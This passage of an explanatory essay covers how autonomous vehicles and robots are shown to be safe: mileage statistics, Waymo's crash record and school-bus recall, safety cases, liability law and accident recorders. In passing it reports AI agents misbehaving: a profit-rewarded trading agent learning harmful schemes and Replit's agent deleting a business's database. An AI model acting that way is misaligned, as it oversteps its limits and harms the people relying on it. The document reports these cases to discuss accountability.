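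The proof also covers a different engine from the one in the laboratory robots. Dennis and colleagues verified a rewritten version with a strict order of priorities, whereas the robots in the original trials used a formula that added up weighted scores.

Larger worlds quickly become too big to search exhaustively. A robot and two people on 25 squares have at most 25³ = 15,625 arrangements. Ten road users on a street divided into 1,000 squares can be arranged in 1,000¹⁰ ways, a 1 followed by 30 zeros, before counting their speeds. Model checkers can skip or merge states, but proof remains most practical for small components with simple inputs, such as a controller that enforces a speed limit.

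Proofs are also rare in machine ethics. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write that most published systems come with no evaluation or only an informal one. Their method translates written ethical rules into a network that software can search for missing, contradictory or circular rules. This check is useful, but rules that pass it can still be bad.

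### How many miles are enough?

Road testing doesn't need a model, because the car drives on real streets among real people. But fatal crashes are rare, so a car can drive a very long way without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, independently of one another. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. If nobody has died after n miles, a high value of r becomes hard to believe. At 95 per cent confidence, statisticians reject any rate that would have given less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The highest rate they can't reject is the one for which

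e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

A widely used figure for American roads is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a car does better than this, its maker needs

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A thousand cars travelling at 30 mph day and night would take just over a year to cover that distance.

A car twice as safe as the average human driver would probably fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles on average, so its chance of causing none is e^(−1.5), or about 22 per cent. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that the robotaxi company Waymo would need a billion miles before anyone knew how its fatality rate compared with that of human drivers. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers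 would cause about 11 deaths over that distance. A company's cars could cause as many as five and still be shown, at 95 per cent confidence, to have a lower fatality rate.

The calculation assumes that the same version of the machine drove all the miles. Suppose a fleet covers 4 million miles a week and its owner replaces the software every 13 weeks. Each version then drives 52 million miles. Even if nobody dies, those miles are evidence only that the rate is below 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human figure. The owner can count the miles of earlier versions as well only by assuming that the new one is no worse. That is usually reasonable after a small correction, but a faulty update can break a system that has worked for years, as happened with Knight Capital's router.

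Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, partly because splitting them by version would give less certain results. It points out that researchers studying automatic braking often group several manufacturers' systems together. Pooling is a fair way to measure what the fleet has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about how future versions will perform.

Engineers can use simulation to put each new version through the same dangerous situations before it reaches the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran this test itself, and crashes between human drivers don't include those that only a computer would cause. Simulation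 is better for finding faults and comparing versions than for estimating how many people a fleet will kill.

### The record on the road

Less serious crashes happen much more often than fatal ones, so a company can measure their rate sooner. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places.

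| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Anyone was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A pedestrian was injured | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| A cyclist was injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

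The crash counts and intervals are approximate because they come from Waymo's rounded figures and treat the human rate as exact. Even the low end of each interval is a large improvement. But the top row is based on only about three crashes, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough to publish a separate result for deaths.

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, which is a good reason to check it. Their crash data came from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Anyone can download the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

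The choice of human benchmark makes a big difference. Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes because drivers don't report about 32 per cent of them to the police. This adjustment accounts for only a small part of the result, since without it the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent.

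The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a study that had not yet passed peer review, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for injury over 25 million miles than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study doesn't compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers alone.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities up to the end of 2024. Companies must report scrapes that most drivers would not report, so the researchers kept only the crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates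 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a reduction of 68 per cent. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied between cities. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's research chief under the heading "Safety Research Partners". But IIHS drew attention to the Austin result, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to flatter the company.

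IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

A group called Impact NYC said that Waymo's cars had more crashes causing serious injury or death than New York's existing hire cars, though fewer injury crashes overall. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says this is wrong. There are so few serious crashes that a small difference in how each side defines "serious" could change the result. Koopman raised a stronger objection when he told The New Republic that most of Waymo's miles come from places with fairly good driving conditions, so they provide little evidence about snowstorms or hurricanes. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people where they now drive, but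 it is not yet evidence about deaths or bad weather.

### Passing the school bus

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that NHTSA began an investigation in October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car had failed to stop. By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 illegal passes. In one, according to Michigan Public (2025), a car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

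NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign. The report also mentions features designed to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, so one well-meant feature may have interfered with another. In December Waymo formally recalled more than 3,000 cars for a software update, which it had finished installing on 17 November.

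Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that the company had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Five of the Austin incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that an earlier update would solve the problem.

The December recall did not settle the matter either. By late January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents, and Education Week (2026) reported that the NTSB had opened its own investigation. NHTSA has since begun examining whether the recall worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. Waymo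 reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record, a website that tracks such cases.

NHTSA opened another investigation in January, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), after a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* reports that she had climbed out of a car in stopped traffic and that the Waymo was travelling at about 17 mph. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so its details are less certain. It also reports that Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks in 2026, which led to another recall. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stalled Waymos blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes.

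### How a safer fleet can make strange mistakes

These failures are consistent with the crash figures, because most of them injured nobody and so don't appear in a count of injuries. For example, a car that passes a stopped school bus and narrowly misses a child has the same crash record as a car that waits.

Software can also remove many human errors while adding a few of its own. Suppose human drivers would have caused 1,000 injury crashes, many of them through drink, speed or distraction. Software prevents 900 of these but causes 80 of a new kind. The total falls by 82 per cent, to 180, even though a careful driver would have avoided all 80 new crashes. The new crashes may hurt different people from those the software saved. For example, a fault around school buses would mainly hurt children.

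All the cars in the fleet share such errors. One person driving past a school bus reveals little about the next driver, but a fault in Waymo's software can affect some 3,000 cars on the same day. A successful correction reaches all the cars too, which is an advantage over retraining human drivers, but the bus case shows that a correction can also fail in all of them at once.

The 23 incidents don't show that Waymo is worse than people at stopping for buses, because people also pass stopped buses illegally. To compare them, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many human drivers passed the same buses. HeadTopics reports that other drivers apparently also failed to stop in one January incident. The Waymo set off after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, so both the worker and the software failed.

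### Joining the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers start with a broad claim, such as that a car can safely carry passengers in Austin without a driver. They divide this into smaller claims and support each one with proofs, tests or records. Waymo says it does this before releasing a new version, by breaking down the possible hazards and setting criteria the car must meet. Waymo's aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk".

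A simplified part of such an argument might deal with school buses. The entries are invented, but they show how one kind of evidence can fill gaps in another.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a bus's lights and stop sign | Tests on recorded images | The images include no low sun or heavy rain |
| Once it recognises them, it stays still | Formal proof of the rule | Another feature can override the rule |
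| The whole car behaves correctly | Simulation and track tests | Each test ends as soon as the car has stopped |
| The car behaves correctly on real streets | Operating record | The record includes crashes but not near misses |

Waymo's cars had a fault that made them stop and then set off too early. The third test would miss this fault if it ended when the car stopped, and the operating record would miss it if it covered only crashes. In Austin, the evidence came largely from cameras on the buses, which were not part of the car or its maker's test programme.

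A safety case is also vulnerable because its writers usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Its writers had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they set out to document its safety when they should have looked for reasons to doubt it.

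The best protection is to have someone independent try to disprove the safety argument, and to reopen it whenever an accident or near miss contradicts one of its claims. If a car passes a bus after a correction meant to prevent this, engineers need to fix the software again and find out why their tests didn't detect the fault, because the same tests may miss the next one.

### What counts as enough?

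This evidence has to be compared with a standard, and the easiest to measure is the average human driver. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, a statement from the association of American state road safety offices, criticises people for expecting driverless cars to be flawless while tolerating human drivers' deadly record. Waymo cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that releasing slightly better cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That is a strong argument for not demanding perfection, if the cars really are better when released.

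But the average driver's record is a low standard. The New Republic puts American road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or about one person in 9,300. Britain's workplace safety regulator suggests 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industry should impose on a member of the public. A driverless fleet that replaced every American driver and only matched their record would slightly exceed that limit.

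A stricter standard is that of a careful driver, which Waymo models in simulations as a sober person who is looking at the danger when it appears. Engineers can compare what the car did in a single situation with what this driver would have done. The school bus incidents were plainly failures by this standard, however well the fleet performs on average. The standard doesn't work for the overall record, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive or how often they crash.

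British workplace law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, they can omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A company with an excellent safety record would therefore still have to make its vehicles stop for school buses if it could do so at a reasonable cost. This standard is harder to express as a single number, but it keeps companies under pressure to improve even after their machines have become safer than people.

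School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to take this kind of precaution by offering no rides while children were getting on and off school buses. The company would have lost a few hours of business on school days, but some passengers would instead have travelled with human drivers, who injure people more often. Routing the cars along streets without bus stops during those hours might have protected the children and kept most of the rides.

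## Who answers for the harm, and how do engineers learn from it?

Whether a company takes a precaution, such as keeping its cars away from school buses, depends partly on what an accident would cost it. That cost depends on who has to answer for the harm, and some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible when a machine learns for itself.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that it is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they controlled it and could have predicted its behaviour. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept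 some harm for which nobody is to blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 and called for a ban.

The usual reply is that somebody decided to release the unpredictable machine. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Danielson compares robots to dogs, which can follow some rules but remain their owners' responsibility. An owner can't predict a particular bite but knows that dogs sometimes bite. Similarly, a firm that rewards a trading agent only for profit may not foresee the exact scheme the agent learns, but after the experiments by Dou and colleagues, it can hardly claim that harmful schemes were unimaginable.

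This reply is more convincing about compensation than about blame. A firm might test its machine thoroughly, limit what it can do, and still cause an injury that no one had thought of. Blaming the firm would be unfair, but making it pay might not be, since it profits from the machine and can buy insurance more easily than the victim can. So there may occasionally be harms for which no one is to blame but someone is still liable.

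### Who paid after the accidents

Uber settled privately with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash, and an Arizona prosecutor later found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the blame for a system that other people designed. The term only partly fits here, because the operator was watching television when she was supposed to be watching the road. But Uber had made her the main safeguard and then barely supervised her, and nobody at the company faced charges for that.

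Cruise paid three penalties over its San Francisco accident: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors. All three were for what Cruise told officials, not for the injuries. Cruise left out of its early reports that the taxi had dragged the woman, and it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a subsidiary of General Motors. California hurt Cruise far more by suspending its driverless permits, partly on safety grounds. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

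Knight Capital's $12 million settlement was about 2.6 per cent of the $460 million it had already lost. The SEC also made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls, which probably did more to prevent a repeat than the payment did. The trading loss punished Knight more than the settlement. The firm needed a $400 million rescue within days, and a rival acquired it the following year. The threat of such a loss had always existed but hadn't prevented the failure, because incentives work only on risks that managers know about.

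None of these cases is a good example of a responsibility gap. People chose Uber's one-second pause and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, and left Knight's old code on its servers. Investigators could trace the harm to these choices even where, as in Tempe, the people who made them weren't penalised.

### How liability changes a design

Suppose a company has 10,000 household robots in use, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone in a year. An injury costs the victim €500,000. A better sensor would cost €30 per robot each year and prevent 80 per cent of the injuries.

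| | Without the sensor | With the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries a year | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cost of injuries | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| Cost of sensors | €0 | €300,000 |
| Total | €500,000 | €400,000 |

Under fault liability, the company pays only if it was careless. Under one test, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. The sensor costs €300,000 and prevents €400,000 of harm, so the company should fit it. Once it does, it isn't at fault, and the victims bear the remaining €100,000.

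Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. It still fits the sensor, but it also has a reason to look for ways to prevent the remaining injuries, including ones that no court would have thought to demand. It must also consider whether each robot is worth selling once it has paid for the injuries. But strict liability can also raise the price of a useful machine or keep it off the market.

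Both rules depend on victims proving their cases. If only one in four succeeds, the company expects to pay €125,000 a year without the sensor. That is less than the sensor costs, so under either rule the company saves money by leaving it out. Proof is especially difficult with robots because the evidence is usually inside the machine or on the maker's servers.

### The European Union's new rules

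The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses this problem. It replaces a 1985 law and keeps that law's form of strict liability. Under the Council of the EU's text, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker of a robot that injures someone is therefore not liable under the directive if the robot met both standards.

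Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or runs on a remote server, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects. Makers can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software still under their control, including an update or a missing safety update.

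Other provisions deal with human inattention. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. A company whose design relies on a bored person to watch a machine that rarely fails would find it harder to blame that person alone.

The directive's preamble also comes close to settling the responsibility gap in law. A manufacturer that gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The one possible exception is the development risk defence, under which a company isn't liable if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the best knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. It is already well known that learning machines can pick up harmful behaviour, so the defence should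 rarely succeed for them. However, courts will have to decide whether the defence fails if the general danger was discoverable, or only if the particular fault was.

If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

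For example, if a household robot spills boiling soup on someone, she no longer has to work out which of its millions of learned numbers caused the spill. She can ask for the robot's logs and rely on their record of how it behaved.

These rules do much less for people whose losses are purely financial. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It wouldn't help someone whose trading agent lost their savings, so its ban on contracts that exclude liability wouldn't override brokers' terms that make customers bear such losses. The business whose database Replit's agent deleted couldn't have used it either. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped with claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in late 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

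### How far countries have got

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that go on the market on or after that date. The original wording said "after 9 December" and was later corrected. Older products stay under the old rules, so for years two identical robots could come under different laws.

EU countries have been slow to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith's count is more convincing because the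 survey gives the date and number of Lithuania's act.

Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four countries. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as the supplier of a robot's software. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had yet to publish a draft. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't normally sue a company under the directive itself. Courts there must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state.

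National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that are keeping the development risk defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A Finnish victim of a robot's unforeseeable behaviour could therefore win a case that a German victim would lose. Finland and Sweden also plan to ease the burden of proof for claimants whose difficulties are less than "excessive", though it is unclear whether the directive permits this.

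Britain, which has left the European Union, still follows the 1985 rules. In October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products too, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the Commission's final report.

### A flight recorder for robots

A court can order a company to hand over records only if they exist. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store timestamped records of the robot's sensor data, motor commands and decisions.

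Winfield later gave the example of a neighbour who finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor, with her care robot wandering nearby. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving. It may have failed to detect her, detected her but failed to make the call, or knocked her over. These faults need different repairs, but without a recording it may be impossible to tell which one occurred.

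Storage is not the main obstacle. A robot that logs 100 four-byte measurements 50 times a second produces

100 × 4 × 50 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 billion bytes a day

or 1.7 gigabytes, so a cheap memory card could hold weeks of it. Video at 5 megabits a second adds 54 gigabytes a day and raises a harder problem, because it would record everything that happens in someone's home. A recorder could overwrite the video every few hours unless the robot detected a fall or a collision.

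Investigators can find out what triggers a learned controller's error by feeding the same sensor data into the same software and then varying the data. They need these tests because a record of the controller's decisions doesn't explain them. The tests work only if the maker keeps every version of the software. With a language model, investigators may also need the random numbers it used to choose its words.

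The NTSB's second-by-second account of the Tempe crash shows how useful such records are. By contrast, the explanation of how the trading bot Lobstar Wilde gave away its holdings relies on what its owner said.

The engineering body IEEE has a standard, IEEE 7001, that lets engineers specify and test this kind of openness. Winfield led the group that wrote it. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A care robot might need a simple "why did you do that?" button for its user and a detailed log for investigators. The standard is voluntary and does not set the level a given robot should reach, so a manufacturer could measure its product against the scale and accept a low score.

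### Who wants to be recorded?

Danielson noticed that recorders were becoming common in trucks but were rare in private cars, even though car crashes are the leading cause of accidental death. He attributed the difference to ownership. A haulage company owns the truck and employs the driver, so a recorder lets the company check on a driver whose interests may differ from its own. A private motorist has little reason to buy a device that could become evidence against him. Rental cars were an exception, which supported his explanation because the driver doesn't own the car.

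Since then, carmakers have fitted simple crash recorders to nearly all new American cars, and the European Union has made them compulsory in new cars. Owners' reluctance matters less when manufacturers or lawmakers decide for them.

The same reasoning suggests which robots will have good recorders. A warehouse that rents its robots would probably want recorders to show whether a robot or a worker was at fault. A robotaxi company owns its cars and needs the data to improve them, but it also controls that data, which could count against it. Cruise had video of the dragging when it filed its incomplete reports. The new liability rules could discourage a household robot's maker from recording much, since it can't disclose data it never stored. However, a missing log might make it harder for the maker to rebut a presumption of defect. A law that requires a recorder would be a more dependable remedy.

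### Reporting crashes in the United States

American law already requires companies to report certain crashes involving cars that drive themselves or that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. The current version of the rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on 16 June 2025. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) explains that a company must file a report if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash and the crash had serious results, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag going off. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because the system handed control back just before impact. NHTSA has enforced this order by fining Cruise for breaking it.

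The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders can work out crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. It also leaves out near misses, such as those around school buses in Austin. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews, another problem that crash reports can easily miss. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the transport secretary asked Congress that month for compulsory safety management systems and national data-sharing. A few weeks earlier, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA had dropped a proposed voluntary programme for companies to share safety information.

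### What aviation does differently

Under an international agreement from 1951, the only purpose of investigating an aircraft accident is to prevent another. The investigators are independent of airlines, manufacturers and prosecutors. In the United States, courts can't use the NTSB's final reports as evidence in claims for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Those who report an unintentional violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty.

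Findings from a Boeing 737 MAX crash led to a design change, but too late to prevent a second crash. In October 2018 one of these aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Its flight recorder showed that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Boeing and the American regulator at first relied on warnings and instructions to pilots, the weakest kind of safeguard, while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months later the same system contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the system to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once each time it was triggered.

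Flying has become far safer over the decades as this system has developed. Reporting may have helped, but engines, radar and training also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from it. In 2000, Wouters and Bos published more direct evidence from a trial of data recorders in company vehicles in Belgium and the Netherlands. They estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20 per cent, but the drivers knew about the recorders and probably drove more carefully. A robot won't behave better because it has a recorder, so any benefit has to come from engineers who study the recordings and change the design.

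Outside transport, robotics has no equivalent of this system. When a robot kills a factory worker in the United States, the workplace safety agency investigates mainly to find out whether the employer broke the rules. Nobody has a general duty to investigate a household robot that injures its owner, or to tell other manufacturers what went wrong. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they may get the cause wrong.

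Trading has better records but a similar gap in investigation. American regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the 2010 flash crash, and exchanges and brokers have since had to build a shared database that tracks every share order from start to finish. The database records what a trading agent did, but not what information it had or what its designers rewarded. Exchanges must also report serious system failures to the SEC. When that rule was still a proposal, WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* noted how closely it matched Knight's mistakes. The rule doesn't cover most brokers, and in 2025 the SEC withdrew a plan to extend it to the largest ones. The SEC also punishes the firms it investigates, so a broker that narrowly avoids a failure like Knight's has little reason to tell anyone.
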